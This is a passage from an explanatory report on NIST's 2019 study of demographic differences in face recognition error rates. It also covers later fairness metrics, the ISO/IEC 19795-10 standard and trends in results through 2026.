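| 0.80 for X, 0.88 for Y | 0.001% | 0.001% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

With separate thresholds, the hundredfold gap in false matches would not appear in the results. The published finding would be that the software rejects members of group Y more often. At a real gate with a threshold of 0.80, the software would reject them slightly less often, and an impostor using a group Y member's passport would be a hundred times more likely to get through.

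A 2016 study by El Khiyari and Wechsler found that software verified men, older people and white people more accurately. Grother and colleagues discount it partly because it compared false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate, and so could not reveal any differences in false matches.

DHS researchers Howard, Sirotin and Vemury introduced the distinction between scores and decisions. They called a difference between groups' similarity scores "differential performance" and a difference in their error rates "differential outcome", which is the subject of NIST's report. If photos of different people typically score 0.30 in one group and 0.20 in another, but none reaches the match threshold of 0.80, there is differential performance without differential outcome.

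One algorithm from Imperial College London shows why both error rates are necessary. Grother and colleagues give these results for it on mugshots. All the results use the same threshold, and the two people in each different-person pair are of the same sex and race.

| Group | FNMR | False matches per 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 1.70% | 50 |
| Asian women | 1.43% | 4 |
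| Black women | 0.36% | 2.5 |
| White women | 0.77% | 1 or fewer |
| American Indian men | 1.21% | 25 |
| Asian men | 0.51% | 1.6 |
| Black men | 0.21% | 1 or fewer |
| White men | 0.62% | 1 or fewer |

The software failed to recognise black women about half as often as it failed to recognise white women, but it confused black women with one another more often. A newspaper could use the first result to report that the software treats white women worse, or the second to report that it treats black women worse. American Indian women had the highest rates of both errors.

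### Choosing realistic impostors

To measure false matches, a tester has to pair photos of different people. FERET and the early vendor tests compared everyone with everyone, so many pairs were of people as different as a young Polish man and an elderly Vietnamese woman. Hardly any software would confuse those two, and few thieves would try to use the passport of someone who looked so different from them. Testers call these "zero-effort" impostors.

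Random pairing dilutes the error rate. Suppose the test population is spread evenly over two sexes, five age groups and 24 countries, which makes 240 groups. Only about one random pair in 240 comes from a single group. If the software falsely matches 0.1% of the pairs within a group and never confuses people from different groups, the FMR over all pairs is

0.1% / 240 ≈ 0.0004%

An impostor who carried a passport from someone of the same sex, age and country would have a chance of success 240 times higher than this figure. In practice, software also confuses people from neighbouring groups, so the figure usually understates the risk by less. NIST found that within each country, matching people by sex, age and country raised the false match rate more than tenfold over zero-effort pairs. Howard and colleagues, using one leading commercial algorithm, found a hundredfold increase from matching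 impostors by age, sex and race.

Closer pairing changes the threshold that a careful operator should choose, though it doesn't make the software worse. If a border agency wants an FMR of one in 100,000 against impostors who resemble the passport holder, it needs a higher threshold than tests on random pairs suggest, and the gate will then refuse more honest travellers. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade already allowed only same-sex pairs in the tests it sponsored.

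Grother and colleagues suspect that face recognition testers took over random pairing from fingerprint testing. Genes have no clear influence on the arrangement of ridges on a finger, so there is less reason to expect people of the same ancestry to have similar prints. Iris recognition appears to be similar, since a 2019 DHS study found no more false matches among people of the same sex, age and race than between such groups. Facial features are partly inherited, so random pairing suits face recognition poorly. The correction also matters apart from bias, because any FMR from random pairs understates the risk from a thief who takes even a little care to choose a victim who looks similar.

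### False matches varied most

False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Most of the algorithms, but not all, had large differences in false positive rates.

#### Region and race

With the good-quality immigration photos, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. They were somewhat less common among people from South Asia and Central America, and least common among Eastern Europeans. For example, when the Imperial College algorithm compared photos of two people of the same sex, it falsely matched 0.0046% of Polish pairs and 0.24% of Vietnamese pairs, a fiftyfold difference.

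False match rates for East Africans were often about a hundred times those for Eastern Europeans. NIST compares this to protecting an account with a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one. Almost every algorithm had its highest rates on Somali faces. The algorithms also tended to confuse West Africans with people from the Caribbean, but seldom with Ethiopians or Somalis, so treating "African" as one category would have hidden much of the pattern.

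In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. At a threshold that gave white men an FMR of 0.01%, the Imperial College algorithm had an FMR of 0.68% for American Indian women and 0.47% for American Indian men. NIST didn't know why. Duplicate records, which had caused apparent false positives in the 2018 search test, are an unlikely explanation. NIST compared three million pairs in each group, so a rate of 0.68% means about 20,400 matches, against 300 for white men. Only a very large number of clerical errors could produce that difference, and fingerprints support the identities in these records.

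The accompanying news release was less precise about which groups had which results. It says false positives for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. With the Imperial College algorithm, Grother and colleagues' main example, the FMR in the mugshots was about 2.5 times that of white men for black men, and about 10 times for black women. The hundredfold differences they describe in detail are between people born in Africa and people born in Eastern Europe.

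#### Sex and age

In most algorithms and collections, women had false match rates two to five times those of men. The effects of sex and origin can combine. For one cluster of algorithms, the false match rate was near the intended 0.003% for Eastern European men, about 0.012% for Eastern European women and about 0.3% for West African women, roughly a hundred times the rate for Eastern European men.

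False matches were also more common among the oldest adults and the youngest children. Using visa photos, NIST set a threshold at which the Imperial College algorithm falsely matched one in 10,000 pairs overall. At that threshold, it falsely matched about one in 100 pairs of children aged four or under. A border gate system meant for adults could therefore offer very little protection against a child travelling on another child's passport.

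#### The exception in algorithms from China

Several algorithms from Chinese developers, including Megvii, Dahua, Hikvision and Yitu, did not have the usual high false match rates for East Asians. Some had lower rates for East Asians than for white people. This is strong evidence that a high false match rate for a group isn't an unavoidable result of how its members look.

These developers may have trained their software on more East Asian faces, which would explain some of the results but not all of them. Yitu said at a 2017 meeting that its training data included around a billion photos of Chinese nationals. But algorithms from Deepglint and SenseTime, also Chinese companies, showed the common pattern. Yitu's algorithm also had smaller differences for West Africans, who would hardly appear in a collection of Chinese photos. And the few algorithms that NIST understood to come from India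 and Bangladesh were no better than others on South Asian faces. NIST couldn't test the explanation directly because it didn't have the companies' training data.

### False negatives depended on the photo

In mugshots, the most accurate verification algorithms failed to match fewer than 0.5% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in 100,000. Black people had the lowest FNMR, and Asians and American Indians had the highest. When NIST compared immigration portraits with border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest FNMR. The more accurate algorithms typically failed two or three times as often for people born in Somalia as for people born in El Salvador.

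Photo quality is a likely reason for the change. In the late 1990s, the FBI asked NIST for guidance on taking mugshots, and the resulting standards accounted for both dark and light skin. At the border, officers photograph travellers quickly, often in front of bright lights, and NIST's staff saw that many dark-skinned faces in these photos were underexposed. However, the mugshots show people arrested in the United States while the border photos show travellers born abroad, so the two tests differed in more than their lighting. The time between photos of the same person may also have differed by race in the mugshots, and ageing greatly affects false negatives.

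A good algorithm could avoid most of these errors. In the border comparisons, FNMR ranged from about 0.1% to more than 10% depending on the algorithm. The best algorithm, from VisionLabs, had an FNMR below 1% for nearly every group and below 1.4% for its worst two, Liberian and Somali women under 45. When both images were good-quality immigration portraits, errors were so rare that NIST had difficulty measuring any difference between groups.

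NIST found the largest demographic differences in false positive rates in well-lit, standard portraits, so better photos don't solve this problem. An agency that buys better cameras may reject fewer dark-skinned travellers without making it any harder for an impostor to use their passports.

Women were also harder to verify than men in most cases, but there were many exceptions. Among people from Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica, for instance, the software more often failed to recognise men. Grother and colleagues conclude that the data don't support any universal statement about how false negatives vary by sex and age.

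### When the software searches a database

In its search tests, NIST used only mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. One gallery held 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, a second 500,000 black men and 500,000 black women, and a third 800,000 black men and 800,000 white men. Each person's search photo was taken in a different calendar year from the enrolled photo, but no more than five years later. The equal numbers kept one group from producing more false positives just because the gallery contained more people like them.

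Many algorithms had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) about ten times as high for black women as for the comparison group at the same threshold. The algorithms usually missed black men less often than white men, and they generally missed women more often than men of the same race. One exception was that searches for white women were more likely than searches for white men to put the right person near the top of the list.

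Some developers had largely removed the false positive differences. Grother and colleagues could detect none in algorithms from IDEMIA, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. One of them, NEC-3, was by many measures the most accurate search algorithm NIST had tested. The false positive rates of these algorithms also hardly changed with the size of the database, which suggests they don't simply make a separate one-to-one comparison with every enrolled face. They may instead normalise their scores against the rest of the database, as some systems did in FRVT 2002, but black-box tests can't confirm this. IDEMIA had described its approach at a NIST conference in 2018.

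The result is encouraging but narrow. It concerns false positives in searches of good-quality mugshots, and the balanced experiments covered only young black and white adults. It doesn't show that the same companies' verification software treats groups equally.

In police searches without a threshold, the software returns the same number of candidates whatever the person's race or sex. The scores beside those faces may still be higher for black women, and a reviewer who sees the scores might become too confident. A 2011 study of fingerprint examiners found that the order of the candidates influenced them, but found little sign that the scores did. Nobody had tested whether the same was true of reviewers comparing faces from different groups.

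### What NIST took from others

Much of the report's method already existed. NIST took its terms for differences in scores and outcomes from Howard and colleagues, who had tested one commercial algorithm on 363 volunteers. Howard's team had also developed a formal method for ranking age, sex and race by how informative each is about the false match rate, whereas NIST arranged its pairings by hand. The term "demographic differential" came from a draft technical report for the international standards body ISO.

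At the Florida Institute of Technology, Krishnapriya and colleagues had compared mugshots of 10,350 African Americans and 2,769 white people. They had found about ten times as many false positives among the African Americans, and fewer false negatives. They had also pointed out that ordinary error trade-off curves conceal what happens at a fixed threshold. A curve shows which pairs of error rates are possible for a group, but readers can't tell which pair a given threshold produces unless the thresholds are marked. NIST's charts connect the points on different groups' curves that share a threshold.

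Cavazos and colleagues had tested four algorithms on photos of 389 people and found roughly ten times as many false positives for Asian faces as for white ones. They also discussed how pairing people by race and sex changes the result. One of them, Phillips, had led the FERET tests and continued to work on face recognition at NIST, so the study didn't come entirely from outside the agency.

NIST mainly added scale and coverage. The earlier studies used one to four algorithms, some of them old or inaccurate research software. NIST tested most of the industry and extended the work to 24 countries and to database searches. In one experiment, it ran 126 algorithms on 195 billion pairs each, or nearly 25 trillion comparisons. A small study could not have found both the common pattern and the exceptions from China, because it would have included too few algorithms of either kind.

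So the report is mixed evidence that practical testing builds measurement science. University and DHS researchers supplied several of the central ideas, but NIST could apply them to almost every product and keep doing so. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, NIST still pairs impostors by sex, age group and region of birth, and fixes one threshold for each algorithm.

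### Can an operator correct the difference?

An operator who discovers a false match problem can raise the threshold. Grother and colleagues give the example of a system that meets its target FMR of one in 5,000 for one group but has an FMR of one in 1,000 for another. A higher threshold can bring the second group's FMR down to one in 5,000, but the system will then reject more genuine users from both groups, and the first group's FMR will be lower than the target. The operator may decide the change isn't worthwhile if the second group rarely appears, as with elderly people at a nightclub.

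Krishnapriya and colleagues had suggested giving each group its own threshold. A passport gate could read the holder's age, sex and nationality and look up the threshold for that group. NIST rejected this idea, partly because criminals might learn which countries' passports had low thresholds and trade in stolen ones. That objection is weaker than it appears because, as Grother and colleagues acknowledge, an impostor would still do best with a passport from someone of the same sex, age and ethnicity. The practical difficulty seems more serious, because every operator would have to run a large test to find the right thresholds and then record and use each person's group correctly.

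It would be better if developers fixed the algorithms, and since 2017 NIST had been sending them verification results broken down by demographic group. But developers mainly competed to lower their overall FNMR, because that was how NIST ranked them. Grother and colleagues said they planned to report accuracy in a way that would also reward equal false positive rates. They expected the metric to shape the software, as with the search algorithms of 2018.

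### Objections to the report

#### It doesn't explain the differences

NIST measured the differences but didn't try to find their causes. It didn't retrain any algorithms or build a statistical model to separate the effect of race from those of lighting, height, head position and the time between photos. Grother and colleagues say that such a model would need more information about each photo than they had, and a separate analysis for every algorithm.

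That defence is reasonable for a buyer's guide, because a border agency can choose the product with the smaller difference without knowing what caused it. Developers need to know the cause, since they can waste a great deal of effort collecting more faces if the cause is something else. NIST's current page lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of false positive differences, and the results from China support this, but the 2019 study could not confirm it.

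#### It has no measure of skin tone

NIST reported errors by race label and country. Many readers would have expected it to use skin tone, because the MIT studies had drawn attention to darker-skinned women. Grother and colleagues argue that estimating skin tone from millions of photos would require another algorithm, which might have demographic differences of its own. Underexposure would also make people look darker than they are.

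This explains why NIST didn't do it for the full collection, but doesn't rule out a smaller study. Cook and colleagues, working with DHS, had measured the skin reflectance of 525 volunteers and examined its effect on scores from eleven cameras. Without such a measurement, nobody can tell from NIST's figures whether a high false match rate among Somalis is related to skin tone. The high rates among Vietnamese and American Indian people suggest that skin tone is at most part of the explanation.

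#### Its photos are too good

NIST used no surveillance video or internet photos. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had written that NIST's tests "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Grother and colleagues answer that they found large false positive differences even with good photos, and that the border collection included poor ones. They add that governments have worked to make the photos in their real systems meet the standards.

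The reply is convincing for passports and visas, but less so for police searches that use pictures from shop cameras. NIST's results show that poor photos raise false negatives and can change which group has the most, so the ranking of groups by false negatives in mugshots may not hold for dim video.

#### The best algorithms show little difference

The industry read the report as good news. Parker, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a 2020 paper for the Security Industry Association, argued that face recognition worked far better across groups than the press had reported. Ratios can make small numbers look alarming. The Imperial College algorithm's tenfold difference for black women, for example, was a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. Only 4 of 116 algorithms had an FMR above 1% for any group in the mugshots. The six companies whose search algorithms had undetectable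 false positive differences included suppliers to the FBI and to US border control.

Parker is right that people should see the actual rates as well as the ratios, but some of the paper's evidence doesn't support its conclusions. Parker quotes NIST as finding that any demographic differences are "much smaller". In NIST's report, that phrase comes from a passage comparing false negatives with the errors of the classifiers MIT tested, whereas the large demographic differences were in false positives. Parker also writes that the most accurate technologies had undetectable differences between groups, but NIST said this only of false positives in certain search algorithms.

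Nor is an FMR of 0.1% always small. Parker gives a flight with 250 passengers as an example of a database too small to produce many false positives. Suppose, as a worst case, that everyone on the passenger list has the same sex and race as the person in the search photo, who isn't on the list. If each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5% at an FMR of 0.01%

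1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22% at an FMR of 0.1%

A real flight would have a more mixed group of passengers, and an airline could set a stricter threshold. Still, a tenfold difference between two small rates can become a practical problem once the software makes a few hundred comparisons. Parker also wrote that face recognition had not contributed to a mistaken arrest in the United States, but later cases made that statement out of date.

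The strongest part of the paper concerns Somalia. One of the most accurate verification algorithms had an FMR of about 1% for Somalis and 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia. Parker finds it implausible that ethnicity alone could explain a fourteenfold gap between such closely related populations, and suspects labelling errors or differences in how the photos were taken. Grother and colleagues had already considered the labels. Their figure for Somali men came from 1.7 million comparisons of 1,974 people. The rates were also high when they compared Somalis with Ethiopians, even though the same person is unlikely to appear in the records under both nationalities. Average scores were high too, so a few bad records could not have caused this. They noted that most Somali women in the photos wore a head covering that left only the face visible, but the men almost never did.

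These checks make labelling errors very unlikely. They don't rule out a shared feature of the photos, such as lighting or camera type, as a cause. Grother and colleagues called for more work on the Somali results.

Even with a full explanation of the demographic differences, the people who run these systems would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Grother and colleagues observe that nobody had formally specified a limit for any use of biometrics. A tenfold difference might matter little on a phone whose owner can use a passcode instead, but a great deal on a watchlist where a false match leads to detention.

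## Reducing many group error rates to one number

A buyer comparing a hundred products can't work through the 1,200 pages of charts in NIST's 2019 report, and a developer gains little from treating groups equally if rankings don't show it. In July 2022 NIST published Interagency Report 8429, a draft for comment on how to summarise each algorithm's group differences in a few numbers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, much of the draft explains candidate statistics and their drawbacks, and NIST found none ideal.

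### Rival proposals

*Fairness in Biometrics* (2020), by de Freitas Pereira and Marcel of the Swiss research institute Idiap, had introduced the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR). It takes the largest gap between any two groups in false match rate (FMR) and the largest gap in false non-match rate (FNMR), weights them, and subtracts the result from 1:

FDR = 1 − α · (largest FMR gap) − (1 − α) · (largest FNMR gap)

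A score of 1 means every group has the same error rates. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel tried the measure on two invented systems, and the fair one scored consistently higher than the unfair one.

Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, point out that real FMRs and FNMRs are on very different scales. If groups' FMRs range from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and their FNMRs from 1% to 2%, the FDR with equal weights is 0.9949. Eliminating the thirtyfold gap in FMRs would raise the score only to 0.9950.

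In 2021 NIST proposed the Inequity Rate, which uses ratios instead of gaps. It combines the worst group's FMR divided by the best group's with the same ratio for FNMR. A thirtyfold difference between groups therefore counts the same however small the rates are. But the measure has no upper limit, and it is undefined if any group's FMR or FNMR is zero. NIST later replaced the best group's rate with the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists this version as the Worst-case Error-Rate Metric.

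Howard works at the Maryland Test Facility, where DHS has biometric systems tested. He and five colleagues looked for a measure that has a fixed, intuitive range and still works when a group has no errors. They chose the Gini coefficient, a measure of spread from 1912 that economists use for income inequality. They combined its FMR and FNMR versions into one measure, which they called the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE).

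To compare the proposals, Howard's team needed both error rates for each group, at one threshold per algorithm, for many algorithms. NIST had published these in an annex to the 2019 report, but not in a machine-readable format, so the team copied the values by hand and put the dataset online. NIST ran the test for buyers and policymakers, but the results also provided the data for research on how to measure fairness.

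All these measures can merge the two kinds of error into one score, which hides how much each kind differs between groups, the information a buyer most needs. In July 2022, the worst group's FNMR for an algorithm from Corsight was 1.01 times the geometric mean, while its worst FMR was 20.63 times the mean. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root, which weights them equally, gives about 4.6. An algorithm with a ratio of 4.6 for both errors would get the same score, but it would turn away honest travellers from some groups far more often than from others, which Corsight's hardly did.

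*Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) instead proposes three measures based on the distributions of similarity scores. It argues that error rates depend only on the chosen threshold and the few comparisons that lead to wrong decisions, while the scores describe the underlying software. These measures may be more useful to a developer looking for the source of a problem than to a border agency, which has to set a threshold anyway.

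### The measures in NIST's table

NIST's current table for verification software, last updated in March 2025, reports the two kinds of error separately. For false matches, it divides people into 50 groups by region of birth (five), age (five) and sex (two), then gives five summary measures for each algorithm.

For example, a hypothetical algorithm might have FMRs of 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003 for four groups. The arithmetic mean of these rates is 0.00011. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is about 0.000055.

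| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst over best | 0.0003 / 0.00001 | 30 |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 0.0003 / 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 0.0003 / 0.000055 | 5.5 |
| Mean absolute log ratio | Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.50 |
| Gini coefficient | See below | 0.71 |

The worst group's rate makes up about two-thirds of the sum used to compute the arithmetic mean, so dividing by that mean makes the group look less unusual than it is. With four groups, the ratio of the worst rate to the arithmetic mean cannot exceed four. The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal ratios, which suits rates that differ by factors of ten, and Biometric Update reports that NIST treated the worst rate divided by the geometric mean as the leading candidate. A mean absolute log ratio of 0.50 means that a typical group's rate differs from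 the geometric mean by a factor of about 3.2 (10^0.5).

*A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) gives the Gini coefficient for n groups as

G = [n / (n − 1)] · Σ |FMRᵢ − FMRⱼ| / (2n² · mean FMR)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of groups. Here the differences add up to 0.00188, so

G = (4/3) · 0.00188 / (2 · 16 · 0.00011) ≈ 0.71

A result of 0 means all the rates are equal, and 1 means one group has all the errors. The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for small numbers of groups. It adds a third to the result with four groups but only 2% with fifty. On its table page, NIST describes the coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, without the 2 in the denominator. That formula would give 1.4 for the invented algorithm, outside the range of 0 to 1 that NIST states elsewhere, so the description is probably imprecise.

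None of the five measures shows which group has the worst error rate, so the table also lists ratios that compare particular groups, such as East Africans with Eastern Europeans, women with men, and people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35.

The part of the table on false negatives is less detailed, dividing people only by region of birth. For these results, NIST compares airport photos with good portraits and sets a stricter threshold, for an overall FMR of 0.00001 instead of 0.00003. A buyer who compares an algorithm's two sets of results is therefore looking at two different settings of the software.

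### Where the measures mislead

Small changes to the four-group example show how each measure behaves.

| Change | Worst over best | Worst over arithmetic mean | Worst over geometric mean | Mean absolute log ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Best group has no errors | Undefined | 2.8 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.75 |
| Two more groups at 0.00001 | 30 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
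| Every rate falls tenfold | 30 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

#### Groups with few or no errors

If any group's error rate is zero, the geometric mean is also zero and the ratio is undefined. Vemury and Howard still listed this as an open question for the international standard in November 2022. A tester could replace the zero with a small number, but the ratio depends heavily on which number is used. If the best group had no false matches in 100,000 independent comparisons, by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 0.00003. Using that value gives a worst-over-geometric-mean ratio of 4.2, while using 0.000001, which is also consistent with the data, gives 9.7.

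Rates just above zero cause a related problem. If the error rate for the best group falls by a factor of 100 and the other rates stay the same, the ratio rises from 5.5 to 17, even though nobody is worse off. NIST was concerned in 2022 that an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another can look worse than one with high rates for both.

Chance alone can also produce a difference between groups. For example, software might treat 50 groups exactly alike in a test where each group is expected to have five false matches. If the comparisons are independent, there is an even chance that at least one group will have 11 or more, which is more than twice the expected number. There is also a 29% chance that at least one group will have none, which leaves the ratio undefined. As testers divide people into more and smaller groups, chance may account for more of the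 worst group's apparent disadvantage.

#### More groups

In the table's third row, the tester adds two groups with low error rates, perhaps by splitting one region into three. The software hasn't changed, but the ratio of worst to geometric mean rises from 5.5 to 9.7. This ratio therefore isn't comparable between tests that use different groups. The same problem arises within NIST's own table, where a ratio for false matches covers 50 groups and a ratio for false negatives covers only a few regions.

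Busch, Doersch and colleagues (2024), in *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability*, found another weakness in the Gini coefficient when they considered using it for photo quality scores. In an invented example, two groups had average scores of about 90 and a third had 77. The fairness score, 1 minus the Gini coefficient, was 0.95, which they considered much too favourable. They tried cubing it to make such differences more visible. The problem is less severe for false match rates, because these can differ by factors of a hundred, but the coefficient can still hide one badly treated group among many.

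In a hypothetical test on 50 groups, algorithm A has a false match rate (FMR) ten times higher for one group than for the other 49. Algorithm B has the same two rates, but the higher one applies to 25 groups and the lower one to the other 25.

| Measure | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst over best | 10 | 10 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.42 |

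A buyer who sorts by worst over geometric mean will choose B, and one who sorts by Gini will choose A. Worst over geometric mean measures how far one group stands out from the rest, and B's worst groups don't stand out much because half of all groups share their disadvantage. Gini measures how unequal the whole set is. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports a consistent finding from the testing company Fime and its academic partners, that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

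#### Fewer errors for everyone

If every rate falls tenfold, none of the five measures changes. This can't happen with false matches in NIST's table, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall FMR. The limitation matters more for false negatives. If a developer cuts one group's FNMR from 2% to 0.2% and another's from 1% to 0.1%, the ratio between them is still two.

A ratio can also be perfect when the software is useless. Vemury and Howard point out that an algorithm that declares every pair a match has an FMR of 100% for every group, so it counts as completely fair. They recommend looking at accuracy and fairness together, and keeping only the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both. Applied to the 2019 data, this cut 127 candidates to nine. One of the nine, from Intellifusion, had an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37. Another, from Didi, was more accurate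 but less equal, with an FNMR of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54. The method doesn't rank those two, so the buyer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for equality.

### The international standard

Work on a standard began before most of these measures existed. The joint biometrics committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) registered the project in August 2020. Its first four working drafts drew 309 comments. According to *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*, a Biometric Update article, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard of the Maryland Test Facility co-edited the standard. ISO published it as ISO/IEC 19795-10 in October 2024 (ISO, 2024).

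A tester who wants to claim conformity has to write a plan before running the test. The plan must name the groups, the measures and the size of difference the tester is looking for. It must also explain how many people the test needs and how the tester will determine each person's group. Testers have to report any way the test differs from the conditions in which the system will operate. Other clauses cover uncertainty, the choice of threshold, and differences in how long the system takes or how often it fails to capture a usable photo.

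The plan is a useful safeguard because a tester who can choose from fifty groups and five measures after the test can nearly always find a flattering combination.

For comparing more than two groups, the standard describes two measures, worst over geometric mean and the Gini coefficient. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide deck updated in December 2025, calls both mandated. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* notes that the standard does not prescribe a single overall fairness score. These statements are compatible because two measures for each of two error rates make four numbers, not one. By late 2022 the editors had dropped combined scores such as GARBE from the main method, and the published standard covers them only in a non-binding annex. Dropping them was a good decision because a combined score can hide so much.

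#### How people are assigned to groups

The standard advises testers not to infer a person's group from the face photo. A distorting lens, for example, could make a face look wider, which could change both the group the tester assigns and the similarity score. The tester would then find a link between group and accuracy that the lens had caused.

According to Busch and colleagues, the standard also forbids testers to use birthplace as a proxy for ethnicity. But according to NIST's slides, its search test does this because NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity. Grother belonged to the group that wrote the Busch report, so NIST presumably knows of the conflict. It could avoid the conflict by reporting the results only as differences between regions of birth, as it already labels them in its tables. Readers would then have to judge how far the results apply to, for example, Americans of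 West African descent.

#### What the standard adds to measurement science

This is stronger evidence for measurement science than NIST's 2019 findings alone. NIST had collected the error rates to inform decisions about a technology already in use. Researchers at a DHS test facility then used them to find faults in the existing measures, including one of NIST's, and within five years a committee had turned the remaining measures into an international standard. The methods have also spread beyond the software NIST tests. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* applies them to systems that recognise speakers by voice, and *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* reviews them for a benchmark of general-purpose AI models that compare faces.

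However, the standard is not settled. *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a revision began in January 2025, less than four months after the standard was published.

### The missing limit

In 2019, NIST found that there was no formal limit on demographic differences. ISO states in the text of its standard that the standard does not set one either, but that regulators or purchasing rules can do so using its methods.

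Vemury and Howard reported in 2022 that laws adopted or proposed in the European Union, the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom generally either banned discrimination or required an assessment of group differences. At that time there was no agreed way to measure a violation. There is now, but a company that measures a ratio of 5.5 still can't look up whether that ratio passes.

Testers have filled the gap with their own definitions. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), which examined services that check people's identity online, set a rule for calling a product inequitable and applied it only to false negatives. That is reasonable for a study of whether honest users pass, but a study that defined "inequitable" differently could reach the opposite verdict on the same product.

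The harm from a false match depends on how the system is used, so no single ratio could be right for every use. NIST's slides give the example of a casino looking for big spenders, where a false match might get someone free hospitality. In a shop or stadium, it might get them thrown out.

An agency could instead limit the error rate of the worst-treated group, for example by requiring that no group's FMR exceed one in 10,000. It would raise each product's threshold until the worst group met that limit, then compare the products' FNMRs at those settings. A product with very unequal FMRs would need a higher threshold, which would raise its FNMR. This rule works even if some groups have no errors, and adding groups with low error rates doesn't change the result. But small groups would still produce unreliable results, and a product could pass while one group's FMR was thirty times another's,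 which some people would consider unfair however low the rates were. NIST already publishes each algorithm's worst FMR at a single threshold, but buyers would need it at a range of thresholds to apply the rule.

### Have the differences shrunk since 2019?

NIST published the 2019 report partly to make developers work on the problem. In 2021 Grother told a European Association for Biometrics (EAB) webinar that several had begun to do so but many had not. Biometric Update's article *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar* also reports that Grother still found differences in every algorithm.

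NIST's published figures don't show whether bias had decreased, as Biometric Update was reporting by July 2022. NIST's 2019 report had mostly compared pairs of groups, while the 2022 figures compare the worst group's error rate with the geometric mean. For nearly all algorithms, the worst FNMR in 2022 was between one and two times the geometric mean. The worst FMR ranged from just over 6 times the geometric mean, for the most equal algorithm, to more than 300 times.

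Corsight's results from that month show how a company can choose a favourable comparison. It announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for black and white men and women, but the rate for its worst group was more than 20 times the geometric mean. Both can be true because the table also covers other regions and the full range of ages.

#### Searches in 2025

The December 2025 slides extend the analysis to database searches, as NIST had planned in 2022. The gallery holds border photos of 349,746 adults born in four regions, and the searches use 858,098 good-quality photos from visa-style applications. The test divides people into eight groups by sex and region, but not by age.

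NIST's examples vary widely. In one, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. In a third, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The gallery distorts these ratios because it has 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing by the relative sizes of the groups gives a rough correction, which changes the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. This assumes that false matches come only from women of the same region, that each woman has the same number of photos on file, and that false positives rise in proportion to the number of people.

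So two differences that look very unequal in the search results may reflect nearly the same difficulty in telling two faces apart. NIST warns that the FPIR figures don't apply to other galleries, and an agency that enrolled mainly West Africans could see the order reversed. For software that searches by making separate one-to-one comparisons, the verification table is a better guide to the algorithm itself.

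#### Results in 2026

In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that leading algorithms were converging on the established benchmarks and that competition was shifting towards other things, including demographics. NIST had hoped for this shift when it began to publish summary measures. But a month later, Singal described the demographic disparities in the latest results as persistent.

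This evidence suggests that some developers have made their software's error rates much more equal across groups, but that the industry as a whole has not. The example with at most a threefold difference shows that a small gap is achievable on NIST's photos, as results from the best search algorithms of 2019 had already suggested. It is much less clear that the tables caused the improvement, because companies that sell to governments also had to worry about lawsuits, legislation and bad publicity.

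NIST could measure the trend properly by running 2019 algorithms and current ones on the same photos, with the same groups and one fixed measure, much as it did for overall accuracy in 2018.

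## From laboratory scores to policing, shops and borders

NIST measures the error rates of software running on stored photos. The more errors the rest of the system adds, from the camera to the person who acts on the result, the less well those rates predict what happens at a gate or in a police search.

### Boarding an aircraft

In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which passengers leaving the country looked into a camera at the gate instead of showing a boarding pass. The software compared each face with photos of the people booked on that flight. A match let the passenger board and, for visa holders, recorded their departure.

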